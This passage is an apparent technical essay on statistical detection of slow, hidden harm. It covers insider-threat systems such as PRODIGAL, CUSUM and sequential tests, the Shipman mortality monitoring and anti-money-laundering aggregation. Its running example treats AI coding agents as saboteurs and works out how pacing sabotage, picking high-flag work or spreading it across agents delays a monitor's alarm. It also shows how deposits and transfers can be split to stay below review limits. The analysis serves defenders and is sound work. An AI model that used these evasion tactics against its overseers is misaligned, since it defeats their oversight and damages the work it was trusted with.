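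p(x) = q(x) × P(real | x) / P(fake | x)

The term q(x) is the density of fake days at x, which the software can calculate because it generated those days. Real days with a low p(x) rank as anomalies. This method needs no examples of attacks, but it will flag any rare combination, whatever the reason.

Another anomaly detector repeatedly splits the data into two random halves and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The halves don't differ systematically, so the classifier can succeed only by memorising oddities, and the cases it memorises most easily rank as most anomalous. The team applied this method to whole user-months. For October 2012, it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.981 and ranked the six malicious users between 30th and 228th out of about 5,500.

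A scripted scenario is based on a story about how a particular kind of insider behaves. PRODIGAL's saboteur script counts how often a user stops security software or modifies high-risk files at unusual intervals. It adds the length of the working day and whether it was a day off, and compares the result with the user's history. It then compares the user with other administrators, including people who act like administrators but don't have the title. It gives extra weight to the days before the user leaves the company. This weighting reflects the usual human case, a resentful employee who plants something on the way out, so it doesn't apply to a saboteur who intends to stay.

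### Combining the detectors

An analyst cannot work through 100 separate rankings, so PRODIGAL merged them into one score for each user-day. This combination, called an ensemble, had to work without labels showing which days were malicious, because a real company doesn't have them.

The method first builds a substitute for the answer key. It marks a case 1 if any detector ranks it in roughly its top 1 percent, and 0 otherwise. It starts the ensemble with the detector whose scores correlate best with these marks. It then tries the remaining detectors, beginning with those that agree least with the ensemble so far, since they are the most likely to add new information. It averages each candidate's scores into the ensemble's and keeps the candidate only if the new average correlates with the marks at least as well as the old one.

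Reardon and colleagues tested this on 16 months of data. The ensemble's ROC area was typically within 5 percent of that of the month's best single detector, which they could identify only afterwards. In the worst month it reached 87 percent of the best detector's area, and in a few months it slightly exceeded it. This consistency is valuable because the best detector kept changing. One detector had the highest area in May 2013, at 0.97, but averaged only 85 percent of the ensemble's area over the whole period.

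Agreement among detectors is still an imperfect guide to the truth. The ensemble usually left out the detector that turned out to be best, because it disagreed with the others. If only one detector out of 100 picks up an attack, averaging the scores can hide it.

The ensemble also beat the scripted detectors in all but three of about 40 comparisons, even when the team chose the script that best matched the planted story. The sabotage results are especially discouraging for scripts. In a scenario called "Passed Over", an employee whose project is ending installs malware on several machines before resigning. The team compared results for two months in which the red team had planted this scenario. The saboteur script was designed to catch almost exactly this kind of person, but it did little better than chance, with ROC areas of 0.50 and 0.66, while the ensemble had 0.75 and 0.86.

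### What PRODIGAL found on single days

The best results that Senator and colleagues reported for user-days were a ROC area of 0.979 and a lift of 65 among the top 50. Multiplying the lift by the base rate gives the precision:

65 × 0.08 percent = 5.2 percent

That is two or three malicious days among the 50. This calculation assumes the detector scores every user-day. Young and colleagues (2013) calculated lift only over the days a detector scored, so a detector that skips days without file activity starts with a higher base rate, and the same lift gives it higher precision.

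The area of 0.979 came from October 2012, when 44 of about 150,000 user-days were malicious. On average, roughly 3,000 innocent days outranked each malicious one. The detector's 50 top-ranked days included 2 malicious ones, its top 1,000 included 11, and its top 5,000 included 37. An analyst would have had to review nearly 5,000 innocent days to find those 37.

September 2012 had 98 malicious user-days. The table shows how many of them each kind of detector placed near the top.

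| Detector | In top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical anomaly (own-past baseline) | 2 | 3 | 72 | 0.970 |
| File indicator | 0 | 17 | 54 | 0.881 |
| Scripted "Ambitious Leader" | 9 | 43 | 48 | 0.806 |

The scripted detector had the smallest ROC area but by far the highest precision in its top 50, at 18 percent. Its script describes a thief who recruits colleagues so that each steals only a few files, so the software combines each user's file activity with that of everyone they exchange instant messages with. The red team's main story that month happened to be very similar, with three insiders stealing files to start a rival company. The detector found the days that fitted the script and almost nothing else, and it gave no score to 33 of the 98. A good script is therefore useful for the cases it fits, but nobody can know beforehand which cases those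 will be.

These episodes were small compared with the users' normal work. Young and colleagues (2014) describe the two groups of three insiders planted in October 2012. One group had 527 inserted events and the other 468, about half a percent of each user's activity for the month. The best detector ranked one group's most suspicious user-day 13th and the other's 17th out of about 150,000. Each malicious user-day had only about 20 extra events among about 1,000, so total volume would not have revealed the insiders. They were detectable because file events surged over five consecutive days. If they had spread the same copying over six months, there might have been no surge.

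The 0.979 also came from an unusually favourable month. Over the 16 months in Reardon and colleagues' final report, the ensemble's ROC area ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. It was lowest in November 2012, when the red team's scenarios were a logic bomb, a theft of encrypted files and an employee using someone else's machine. The best single detector reached only 0.79 that month.

The final report emphasizes finding one good lead in each episode over finding every malicious day. In 85 percent of the inserts, the highest-ranked malicious day had a lift above 10. At a base rate of 0.08 percent, this places it within about the top 125 user-days of the month. With only 44 malicious days, as in October 2012, the same lift could mean a rank as low as 340. An analyst who reads that far finds that day and can then examine the person's other days and contacts. The team also tried accumulating evidence by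 counting how often the same user ranked highly within a month.

Reardon and colleagues did not judge the system by precision, the figure that matters most to analysts, because they considered malicious days too rare for it to be informative. Goldberg, Young and colleagues (2017), in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, said the system was on its way to operational users, but the final report still listed trials with real analysts as future work. The published results therefore show how well PRODIGAL ranked planted episodes, but not whether it ever caught a real insider.

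### Sequence models and language models

Newer detectors try to recover what daily counts throw away. Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM*, keep activities in order. They give each activity a code that combines its type with the hour:

code = type × 24 + hour

With eight types of activity, such as logging on, sending an email or writing to a file, there are 192 possible codes. The software divides a user's work into stretches of up to 50 activities, hides one activity and has a neural network predict it from the others. The network also uses links between activities that follow one another, share a type or have similar features. The software flags the hidden activity if the network gave it a low probability. This can expose a familiar action at an odd point in the day's work, which a daily count would miss.

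They tested the model on two versions of the CERT dataset, a widely used set of invented office records. It detected 100 percent of the malicious activity on one version, with a ROC area of 0.986, and 80 percent on the other, with an area of 0.885. They give the false-positive rates as 0.05 and 0.15, without saying whether these are fractions or percentages. If 0.05 is a fraction, an employee with 1,000 actions a day would set off 50 false alarms daily. If it is a percentage, the employee would set off one every two days, but a company with 5,500 such employees would still get 2,750 a day.

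Language models can read the content of messages, tickets and code. In an early attempt at this, PRODIGAL's researchers trained a simple classifier on 500 instant messages to recognise negative sentiment, and it was right about 70 percent of the time. A present-day model can read a message together with the task it refers to and the resulting code change. The coding firm could use one to assess whether an agent's task required it to loosen a permission check, which can't be determined by counting file events. Ciocarlie and colleagues argue that AI agents could also build models of normal behaviour for each role and explain why an event looks suspicious. That would address another weakness of older systems, which rarely work well at one company after being trained on another's staff.

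The tests so far provide little evidence of how well this works in practice. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used language models to write system log messages and to find the malicious ones. One percent of the messages were malicious, about 12 times PRODIGAL's base rate for user-days, and a higher base rate makes high precision easier to reach. Messages written by a language model may also be easier for a language model to classify than a real company's untidy logs.

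*OrgForge-IT* (2026) generates its synthetic records more carefully, using a simulation that keeps track of the facts. A language model that simply makes up a company's files may date an incident to 3am in a chat and 9am in a ticket, and nobody can tell which is right. The records also include sources missing from the CERT dataset, such as the logs of the system that verifies users' identities. The benchmark tested how well ten language models could pick out suspicious activity and then reach a verdict on it. Doing well on one task did not guarantee doing well on the other. In a case of vishing, in which a caller tricks an employee into helping an attacker, the stronger models differed from the rest by correctly identifying the employee as a victim. An activity score alone would have marked that employee as the culprit.

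Among these newer systems, only Google's *Facade* (2024) ran on a real company's records. It scores an action, such as opening a document, querying a database or sending a request to an internal service, against its context. This includes which resources the person has used before and which ones the person's peers use, so Facade combines an own-past baseline with a peer baseline. It learns from ordinary activity logs, needs no examples of attacks, and can handle a constant flow of new employees and documents without frequent retraining. Google reports "an extremely low false positive rate" and believes Facade is the first detector of its kind precise enough for use in a very large organisation. This is the developer's own assessment, but it is based on live use among Google's staff, so it is better evidence of a working detector than a high score on the CERT data. Facade is best at judging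 whether a person had reason to use a particular resource, so it would have much less evidence of sabotage if someone damaged only the files that their job requires.

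## Adding up weak evidence over time

A detector that scores each task or each day separately throws away evidence. The coding firm's original monitor flags about 1,000 innocent tasks and 8 sabotaged ones a day, so any one flag is almost certainly false. But the sabotage adds about 8 flags to every day's total, and over a long enough period that excess should stand out from chance variation. Armaments factories in the Second World War had a similar problem because they had to check production lines repeatedly for signs of trouble. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes how medical statisticians later adapted wartime quality-control methods to look for unusual numbers of deaths.

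### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if something is wrong, divided by its probability if nothing is. Suppose the firm wants to know whether its flag rate has doubled from 1 to 2 percent. A flag is twice as probable at the higher rate, so its likelihood ratio is 2. An unflagged task has a ratio of 0.98/0.99, slightly below 1. If the tasks are independent, the firm can multiply the ratios together, or, more conveniently, add their logarithms:

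flagged task: ln(0.02/0.01) = +0.693

unflagged task: ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102

One flag therefore offsets 68 unflagged tasks. If 10 of the next 1,000 tasks raise flags, the total is about −3.1, and the odds that the rate has doubled fall by a factor of 23. If 20 of them raise flags, the total is +3.9 and the odds rise by a factor of 50, although no single flag more than doubles them.

### The sequential probability ratio test

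The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s, adds up these logarithms until the total crosses one of two boundaries. At the upper boundary the firm concludes that the rate has doubled, and at the lower one that it is normal. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a miss, the boundaries are approximately:

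upper = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower = ln(β/(1 − α))

With α at 1 percent and β at 10 percent, the two thresholds are 4.5 and −2.3. On average, an innocent fleet would pass the test after about 700 tasks, and a fleet with the doubled rate would fail it after about 1,000.

This test works well for a batch of work that is either good or bad throughout. But an agent may start its sabotage after months of honest work. The firm could restart the test after every clean result, but the total may still be well below zero when the sabotage begins, so it would take longer to reach the upper boundary. Woodall (2006), in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, notes that medical researchers call this effect "credit" and industrial engineers call it "inertia". He also objects to quoting α and β for a test that restarts indefinitely, because such a test is certain to raise a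 false alarm eventually. He recommends measuring how long the test runs before a false alarm.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, removes the credit by never letting the total fall below zero. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. After each task the software updates the total S:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio of task t)

It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. In the firm's test for a doubled rate, a flag lifts S from 0 to 0.69, and the next 68 unflagged tasks bring it back to zero. At the normal rate of one flag per 100 tasks, S tends to fall by about 0.31 per 100 tasks, so it keeps returning to zero. At two flags per 100 tasks, it tends to rise by about 0.39 and eventually reaches h. Because S can't fall below zero, a year of honest work doesn't offset an agent's later flags.

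Among all procedures with the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM also has the shortest average detection delay in the worst case, a result that *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) restates. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the probabilities both before and after the change. The firm might know the probabilities before the change from experience, but only the saboteur knows what they are afterwards.

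The choice of target rate therefore matters, because a chart designed to detect a rise to 2 percent drifts downward whenever the true rate is below about 1.44 percent. An agent could generate nearly 50 percent more flags than honest work would and still seldom trigger an alarm. The firm can run several charts with different targets, but this produces more false alarms. Woodall criticises health researchers for typically testing a chart only on the size of change it was designed to find, which conceals this weakness.

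### How long detection takes

For a well-chosen target, a simple approximation gives the average delay:

delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

Here γ is the average number of tasks between false alarms, and I is the information per task, meaning the average log-likelihood ratio after the change has happened. If the flag rate rises from p₀ to p₁, then:

I = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Because γ appears only inside a logarithm, making false alarms much rarer adds little to the detection delay. Suppose the firm will accept one false alarm every ten years. Its fleet completes 3.65 × 10⁸ tasks in that time, and the logarithm of that number is 19.7. Accepting only one a century would raise the logarithm to 22.0 and lengthen the delay by 12 percent.

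A faint change is much more expensive. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) makes the general point that delay is inversely proportional to the information, which is small when the data look almost the same before and after. The firm's ten sabotaged tasks a day raise its flag rate only from 1 percent to 1.0079 percent:

0.0001 × 0.80 + 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.010079

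The table compares this with two larger rises, with the fleet working at 100,000 tasks a day.

| Flag rate rises from 1% to | Information per task | First-order delay | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 | 5,000 tasks (about an hour) | 3,300 tasks |
| 1.1% | 0.000049 | 400,000 tasks (4 days) | 180,000 tasks |
| 1.0079% | 0.00000031 | 63 million tasks (625 days) | 12 million tasks (about 120 days) |

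The formula above, which gives the first-order delays, is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. It assumes a threshold of h = ln(γ), but *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) points out that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h, and far longer for a faint change. With a threshold of 19.7, the firm's chart for the 1.0079 percent rate would raise a false alarm about once in 30 million years. The firm's target is one in ten years, so it can use a much lower threshold.

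The closer estimates treat S as a random walk with very small steps, which gives:

time between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / I

delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h) / I

In the running example, h is 4.8 and the delay is 12 million tasks. The firm might therefore detect the sabotage in about four months instead of 625 days, but by then the agents would have spoiled about 1,200 tasks. The firm would also have to search the 12 million tasks to find them, since a rise in the overall rate does not identify the tasks that caused it.

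An agent gains by going slower. For small rises, the information is roughly proportional to the square of the rise:

I ≈ (p₁ − p₀)² / (2p₀(1 − p₀))

If the agents sabotage five tasks a day instead of ten, the information falls to a quarter. The delay before the alarm grows from about 120 days to 320, and the number of tasks sabotaged in that time grows from about 1,200 to 1,600. A saboteur with no deadline can therefore do more total harm by sabotaging fewer tasks each day.

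By the same formula, the delay for ten sabotaged tasks a day falls to about 19 days if the monitor's false-positive rate is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent and its detection rate stays at 80 percent. Adding up evidence makes a weak monitor more useful, but it doesn't remove the need for a good one. Thorough checks on randomly chosen tasks may also reveal the sabotage sooner, since each check gives a nearly certain answer instead of a noisy flag.

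### The baseline has to stay still

All of these figures assume that the firm knows its normal flag rate exactly and that the rate never changes, but neither assumption is realistic when the rise is this small. The daily number of flags varies by about 31 in either direction by chance, and the sabotage adds only 8. To measure the normal rate with a standard error of a quarter of the rise, the firm would need about 25 million tasks known to be clean, or 250 days of work. If the agents then took on a project in an unfamiliar programming language, or the firm installed a new version of the model, the flag rate for honest work could easily change by more than the rise from sabotage.

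English hospitals provide an example of a bad baseline. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the government set each hospital trust a target for reducing infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA, using a single year as the starting point. Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust had 23 cases in the baseline year, down from 37 the year before. It then had 40, 41 and 38, and missed its target in three of four years. The baseline count was low by chance, and the trust's infection rate may hardly have changed over that period.

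Averaging over several years would have given a steadier baseline. The coding firm can also average over a longer period, but that period is more likely to include sabotage, which would then count as normal on a CUSUM chart.

### What monitoring could have revealed about Harold Shipman

The best-documented attempt to find slow, deliberate harm with these methods concerns Harold Shipman, a family doctor in northern England who killed patients over more than two decades, most of them elderly women. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. He typically killed them with injections of diamorphine, a medical form of heroin. When an old person dies at home and the family doctor signs the certificate, few people suspect murder, so most of the individual deaths passed as ordinary, even though the total was unusually high. Spiegelhalter and Best describe a 2001 review that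 compared the death certificates Shipman signed with those signed by other local doctors. It estimated that by 1998, the year of his arrest, he had signed certificates for 175 more women and 49 more men aged 65 or over than expected, almost exactly the number of victims in that age group whom the inquiry later confirmed.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied Wald's test to deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over to see when such a count could have raised an alarm. One version of the test, described by Woodall, looked for a doubling in the odds of death compared with local doctors. The alarm would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors were used for comparison. People usually quote the earlier date. An alarm then, 13 years before the arrest, would have saved most of the victims,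 although Shipman had already killed about 64 people. An alarm in 1997 would have come only a year before the arrest.

Even the 1985 alarm could not have been raised in practice, because nobody was collecting death rates for individual family doctors. The inquiry asked researchers at Imperial College London whether routine monitoring could work. In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003) built CUSUM charts for 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. With a threshold designed to detect only very large increases, the charts flagged 12 doctors, including Shipman. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry held after a nurse was convicted of murdering babies, the method would have flagged him about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

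The method flagged 12 doctors, of whom one, Shipman, was a murderer. That is a precision of 8 percent and a lift of 84, which is very good for a screening method. When the researchers lowered the threshold to catch smaller increases, the method flagged 33 doctors and precision fell to 3 percent. The death rate among Shipman's patients was not the most extreme of those that crossed the threshold.

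The other 11 signals probably had an innocent explanation. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined five of the 11 doctors. Their patients had died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the local rate, after adjustment for age and sex. More than a third of the deaths were in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally, and the doctors with the largest share of nursing-home deaths had the highest death rates. Two experienced doctors reviewed the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care.

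That investigation still left some doubt. For 39 of the 153 deaths, both reviewers were unsure whether they would have signed a death certificate, mainly because the notes had too little information. Billett and colleagues also warned against treating nursing homes as a complete explanation, because care there can be poor and nobody knew how many deaths to expect. A doctor who killed nursing-home patients might have been given the same innocent explanation. The work was also slow and expensive, and it covered only one year of each doctor's practice.

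A simulation published in 2008 gave less encouraging results for monitoring whole medical practices. By then patients registered with a practice instead of with one doctor, so colleagues' normal results would dilute a murderer's. The researchers also expected a murderer who knew about the monitoring to move to another practice, so they limited each chart to three years. They added extra deaths to simulated practices modelled on Scottish ones. CUSUM charts were the most sensitive of the three types tested, but they reliably detected more than half of the murderers only when each caused ten extra deaths a year, or 30 over the three years. On real Scottish data, the same charts signalled for between 15 and 28 percent of practices.

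These results transfer fairly directly to AI agents. An agent that the coding firm assigns to old, fragile programs will have a high flag rate for the same kind of reason that a nursing-home doctor has a high death rate. The firm has some advantages: it can rerun an agent's task and check the result, and it loses little by suspending an innocent agent. But it also has to detect an adversary that may know how the chart works, whereas nothing suggests that Shipman tried to keep his numbers below a statistical threshold.

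### Overdispersion

Standard charts allow only for chance differences in death rates between doctors with the same number and type of patients. Real rates vary far more than chance would explain, which statisticians call overdispersion. In the Imperial study, they differed more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for age. Woodall warns that overdispersion can cause many more false alarms, because the charts flag ordinary differences between doctors as signs of trouble.

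The coding firm would have the same problem if its false flags came in clumps. One confusing instruction might produce 30 flags in an afternoon. If such clumps doubled the variance of the daily count, the threshold of 4.8 would give a false alarm about every 16 months instead of every ten years. The firm could raise the threshold to restore the ten-year rate, but it would then take about 200 days to detect the sabotage instead of 120.

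Risk adjustment removes some of this variation by giving each case its own expected rate. Suppose changes to permission code normally raise flags 3 percent of the time and changes to documentation 0.5 percent of the time. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the flag rate, a flag adds 0.69 to the total for either kind of change. But an unflagged permission change subtracts 0.031, while an unflagged documentation change subtracts 0.005. An agent that works on permissions can therefore be flagged about six times as often as one that works on documentation before its total starts to rise.

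Adjustment works only for recorded differences. The Imperial researchers had almost no information on how ill each doctor's patients were or how many lived in nursing homes, so they widened the charts' tolerance to allow for unknown differences. This reduces false alarms but also makes a murderer harder to detect. A wider tolerance has a similar drawback in the coding firm. A saboteur there would do best to operate where honest work is often flagged, because a higher normal rate of flags makes the same amount of sabotage harder to detect.

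Another remedy is to count events that seldom have an innocent cause. England's National Health Service now uses a CUSUM-based chart to monitor maternity units. According to NHS England's *Annex 4*, the system counts stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies carried to full term, because failures of care often cause these deaths and known medical conditions seldom do. Clinical Services Journal's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* reports that a unit must carry out a safety check within eight working days of a signal. A comparable measure for coding agents might be how often they delete security logs without instructions to do so. Such events would be much rarer than general code flags, but each would provide far more information.

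### Multiple testing

Anybody who is tested often enough will eventually look suspicious. If a yearly test wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent doctors, and the results are independent, about 40 percent of them will fail it at least once in ten years. CUSUM accounts for repeated testing of one doctor by setting the threshold according to the time between false alarms, but it doesn't automatically account for testing thousands of doctors at once. If each chart raises a false alarm once a century on average, a system with 27,000 charts, roughly the number of family doctors in England and Wales at the time, will raise about 270 false alarms a year.

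Woodall saw no solution for large numbers of charts beyond raising the thresholds. Higher thresholds delay detection, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval, γ. A coding agent completes about 182,500 tasks in ten years, so a single chart that allows one false alarm in that time has an ln(γ) of 12.1. If the firm gives each of its 2,000 agents a separate chart and still wants only one false alarm in ten years across all of them, each chart's interval must be 2,000 times longer. This raises ln(γ) to 19.7 and increases the first-order delay by 63 percent.

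The benefit of charting each agent separately can be much larger than the drawback. If one agent spoils ten of its 50 tasks every day, its flag rate jumps from 1 percent to 16.8 percent. By the first-order formula, its own chart detects the change after about 60 tasks, little more than one day's work. If ten agents each spoil one task a day, their charts take about 45 days to detect it. The agents spoil about 450 tasks in that time, compared with the 1,200 or so they could spoil before the fleet-wide chart raised an alarm. But if all 2,000 agents share the ten spoiled tasks a day equally, each spoils one every 200 days. Separate charts would then take centuries to detect the sabotage, and only pooling evidence across agents would help.

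A regulator with a large staff may prefer to accept some false alarms and control their share. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of alarms that are false, so it equals one minus the expected precision. Spiegelhalter and colleagues discuss it for the English health regulator, which monitored more than 200,000 indicators of death rates at once. In a smaller example, they looked for unusual changes in infection rates at 168 hospital trusts, and 16 fell outside the range that should contain 95 percent of results. Chance alone would put about eight there, so perhaps half of the 16 were false alarms.

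This calculation covers only false alarms caused by chance. The Imperial researchers estimated that their lower threshold would detect 97 percent of doctors with a real increase in deaths and have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Yet 32 of the 33 doctors who triggered an alarm were not known murderers. Many of them probably had high death rates, so their alarms were statistically correct. Adjusting for multiple testing cannot separate a real increase with an innocent cause from one with a malicious cause.

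### Counting suspicious days in PRODIGAL

Reardon and colleagues used PRODIGAL's records, which combined real office activity with planted insiders, to test a simpler way to accumulate evidence. They took the combined daily scores for 21 months, about 165,000 user-days a month, and looked for users who repeatedly ranked near the top. Each rule set how high a day had to rank, from the top 5 to the top 10,000, and how many such days a user needed within the month, which gave about 300 possible rules. They measured each rule by its lift, counting users instead of user-days.

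Repetition appeared to help a great deal. Average lift was about 4 for users with one day in the monthly top 10, 12 for those with two, 30 for those with three and about 115 for those with four.

The figure of 115 is much less reliable than it looks, because it seems to come from a single user. In one month, the company had 4,124 users, three of whom were planted insiders. A rule that flagged only one user that month, correctly, would have a lift of 4,124/3, or about 1,375. Dividing this by 12 gives almost exactly the reported average of 115. The rule therefore probably flagged somebody in 12 of the 21 months and found an insider in only one of them. A result like this shows that the rule can work, but it is a poor basis for predicting how often it will.

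The results also varied greatly by type of attack. For each scenario, Reardon and colleagues reported the rule that had worked best on it:

| Planted scenario | Average lift of the best rule |
|---|---|
| Administrator steals a secret document ("Snowed In") | 1,375 |
| Worried employee plants a logic bomb ("Layoff Logic Bomb") | 7.7 |
| Employee installs malware before resigning ("Passed Over") | 3.8 |
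| Careful spy panics and leaves ("Panic Attack") | 0.86 |

Detection worked far worse for the two sabotage scenarios than for the document theft. "Panic Attack" was the closest to slow, careful misuse. Its spy acted at irregular intervals and avoided taking documents by email, removable drive or printer, then panicked at news of a polygraph test and stole a large number of files. Even the best rule had to flag 700 of 4,286 users to catch one planted insider, and its lift was slightly worse than that of picking users at random.

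Those figures are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the best rule for each scenario after seeing the answers. With about 300 rules, some will do well by luck, which is another form of multiple testing. A company that had to choose one rule in advance would probably get lower lifts. It would be fairest to choose the rules using some of the months and test them on the others.

Counting high-ranking days also discards much of the evidence that CUSUM would keep. A top-10 rule never counts a user who ranks 11th every day, and a saboteur who keeps each act small may never come near the top. Lowering the cutoff did not solve this. No rule that counted days in the top 10,000 had an average lift above 4, however many days it required. The counts also restarted each month, and the red team confined each planted attack to a single month. CERT, which supplied the red team, had found that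 about two thirds of known insider cases developed in less than a month. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the remaining third, which includes the slowest sabotage.

These rules also often flagged the apparent system administrators who repeatedly topped PRODIGAL's daily rankings. Like the doctors with many nursing-home patients, they produced a real and persistent signal that came from their work. Reardon and colleagues planned to measure how many of the frequently flagged users were administrators, and to ask the company's own analysts how many were worth investigating.

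## Linking accounts and actors that share one scheme

A CUSUM chart adds up the evidence about one actor over time. Someone who controls several accounts can keep each account's total low, so a detector also has to identify which accounts to combine. Banks face the same problem, because people who split up their cash to hide it also spread it over days, branches and helpers.

### Structuring

US banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 for one person in one business day. To avoid the report, a customer might split $45,000 into five deposits of $9,000.

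The bank responds by adding up the deposits. Under the federal rule, reprinted in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat all its domestic branches as one institution, so spreading deposits across five branches in a day does not avoid a report. Using several accounts doesn't avoid one either, if the bank knows who is behind them. FinCEN gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 in cash into his own account and, later the same day, $6,000 into his employer's. If the bank knows he made both deposits, it must report the $11,000.

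This one-day sum misses deposits made on different days. They can still be structuring, as FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) explains, and banks should have systems to detect it. Suppose a bank adds up each customer's cash deposits over ten days and reviews anyone whose total exceeds $20,000. The customer with five deposits of $9,000 would trigger a review at the third deposit.

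A customer who knows this rule can deposit $9,000 twice every ten days without triggering a review, which adds up to $657,000 a year. The rule limits only how fast the customer can move money. A second limit of $60,000 in 90 days would cut the yearly amount to about $243,000, but it would also flag many honest restaurants and shops that take cash.

The sum also doesn't show the customer's purpose, which the legal definition of structuring depends on. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from a council of US bank regulators, warns that when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, bank staff should look at the account's history before assuming structuring. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) confirms that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report, and that the bank needs some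 reason to suspect evasion.

The US Treasury is considering higher thresholds for anti-money-laundering reports and may take account of how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). These changes would probably reduce pointless reports, but a patient launderer can also become a long-standing customer.

### Deciding which accounts belong to one actor

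A bank can only add up deposits it knows are connected. FinCEN describes a customer who gave cash to two agents of a money-transfer business on the same day, to be wired to the same person. Neither agent knew of the other transaction, but the business could see both. The customer was easy to identify in that case, but often the same person appears under different names, or several people act for one person.

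Entity resolution means deciding which records refer to the same actor. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, describes it as an increasingly important part of bank monitoring in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*. Entity resolution connects customers, accounts and transactions with outside data, such as company ownership records.

Matching can use likelihood ratios, as a CUSUM chart does. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, and a typical account has one other account with the same owner. The odds that two randomly chosen accounts share an owner are then about 1 to a million. Now suppose both records show the same date of birth. Two records for one person will agree on it perhaps 98 percent of the time, allowing for typing errors, while the records of two strangers will agree about once in 25,000 times. The likelihood ratio is 24,500,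 which raises the odds to about 1 to 41. If the records also share a surname that 1 person in 1,000 has, the odds become about 24 to 1 in favour of a single owner.

This calculation treats the two matches as independent, so it would wrongly merge twins. It also works badly against anyone who supplies false names and dates. In that case, details that are hard to vary are better evidence. The Wolfsberg Group suggests device identifiers and internet addresses. FFIEC mentions money orders with consecutive serial numbers, the same handwriting or the same small stamp. In the FTC's card-fraud case, shared bank accounts linked the fake merchants.

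Missing a link between accounts lets someone evade detection by splitting activity across them, but linking unrelated accounts can make innocent people look suspicious. If two shopkeepers each deposit $12,000 in ten days, neither exceeds the $20,000 limit, but software that mistakes them for one person will flag both. Wrong links are hard to avoid because a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a matching rule that wrongly links only one pair in a billion still makes about 500 errors.

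Wrong links can also chain together. If account A shares a phone number with B, and B shares an address with C, the software may treat all three as one actor. It could merge 300 small companies because they all use the same accountant's office as their registered address. One way to limit the damage is to store each link as a probability, along with the reason for it, so that an investigator can reject it later.

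Common ownership is another difficult case. One FinCEN ruling deals with a man who was the primary owner of three separately named businesses whose money moved almost as if they were one. When one business's account ran short, money came from the others, and one account paid the employees of all three.

### The shapes that laundering leaves

Many schemes use accounts that really belong to different people, so no matching rule would connect them. The transfers between those accounts may still reveal the scheme. Investigators can draw a network, or graph, in which each account is a point and each transfer is an arrow.

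*Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) uses eight transaction patterns that an earlier simulator, AMLSim, introduced. Legitimate transactions can also form all eight patterns.

| Shape | How the money moves | An innocent example |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | One account pays several others | An employer pays its staff |
| Fan-in | Several accounts pay one | Customers pay a shop |
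| Gather-scatter | Several accounts pay one, which then pays several | A firm collects from customers and pays suppliers |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays several, which all pay the same final account | Staff of one firm pay the same landlord |
| Simple cycle | Money passes through other accounts and returns to its start | Three firms buy from one another |
| Random | Money passes along a chain and does not return | A supply chain |
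| Bipartite | A set of accounts pays another set | Several shops use the same suppliers |
| Stack | A bipartite shape with a further layer | Shops, wholesalers and manufacturers |

A network can be suspicious even when none of its parts are. Suppose banks review any transfer of $10,000 or more, and any account that sends or receives more than $30,000 in ten days. The owner of account A wants to move $24,000 to account Z through five helper accounts. Each of the seven accounts is at a different bank.

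| Helper | Received from A | Sent to Z |
|---|---|---|
| B | $4,800 on Monday | $4,700 on Tuesday |
| C | $5,100 on Monday | $4,950 on Wednesday |
| D | $4,600 on Tuesday | $4,500 on Wednesday |
| E | $4,900 on Tuesday | $4,800 on Thursday |
| F | $4,600 on Wednesday | $4,450 on Thursday |

Each of the ten transfers is about half the limit. A pays a total of $24,000 and Z receives a total of $23,400, so no account triggers a review either. A's bank sees an ordinary fan-out, Z's bank sees an ordinary fan-in, and each helper's bank sees one customer who received some money and made a payment.

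Together, the transfers form a scatter-gather. If 1 person in 1,000 paid Z that week, the chance that five randomly chosen people all did so is 1 in 10¹⁵. That number overstates the case, because people paid by the same account are not a random sample, and five colleagues could easily share a landlord. The amounts are better evidence, because tenants don't usually pay a landlord 97 or 98 percent of their wages within two days of receiving them.

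### How software searches for them

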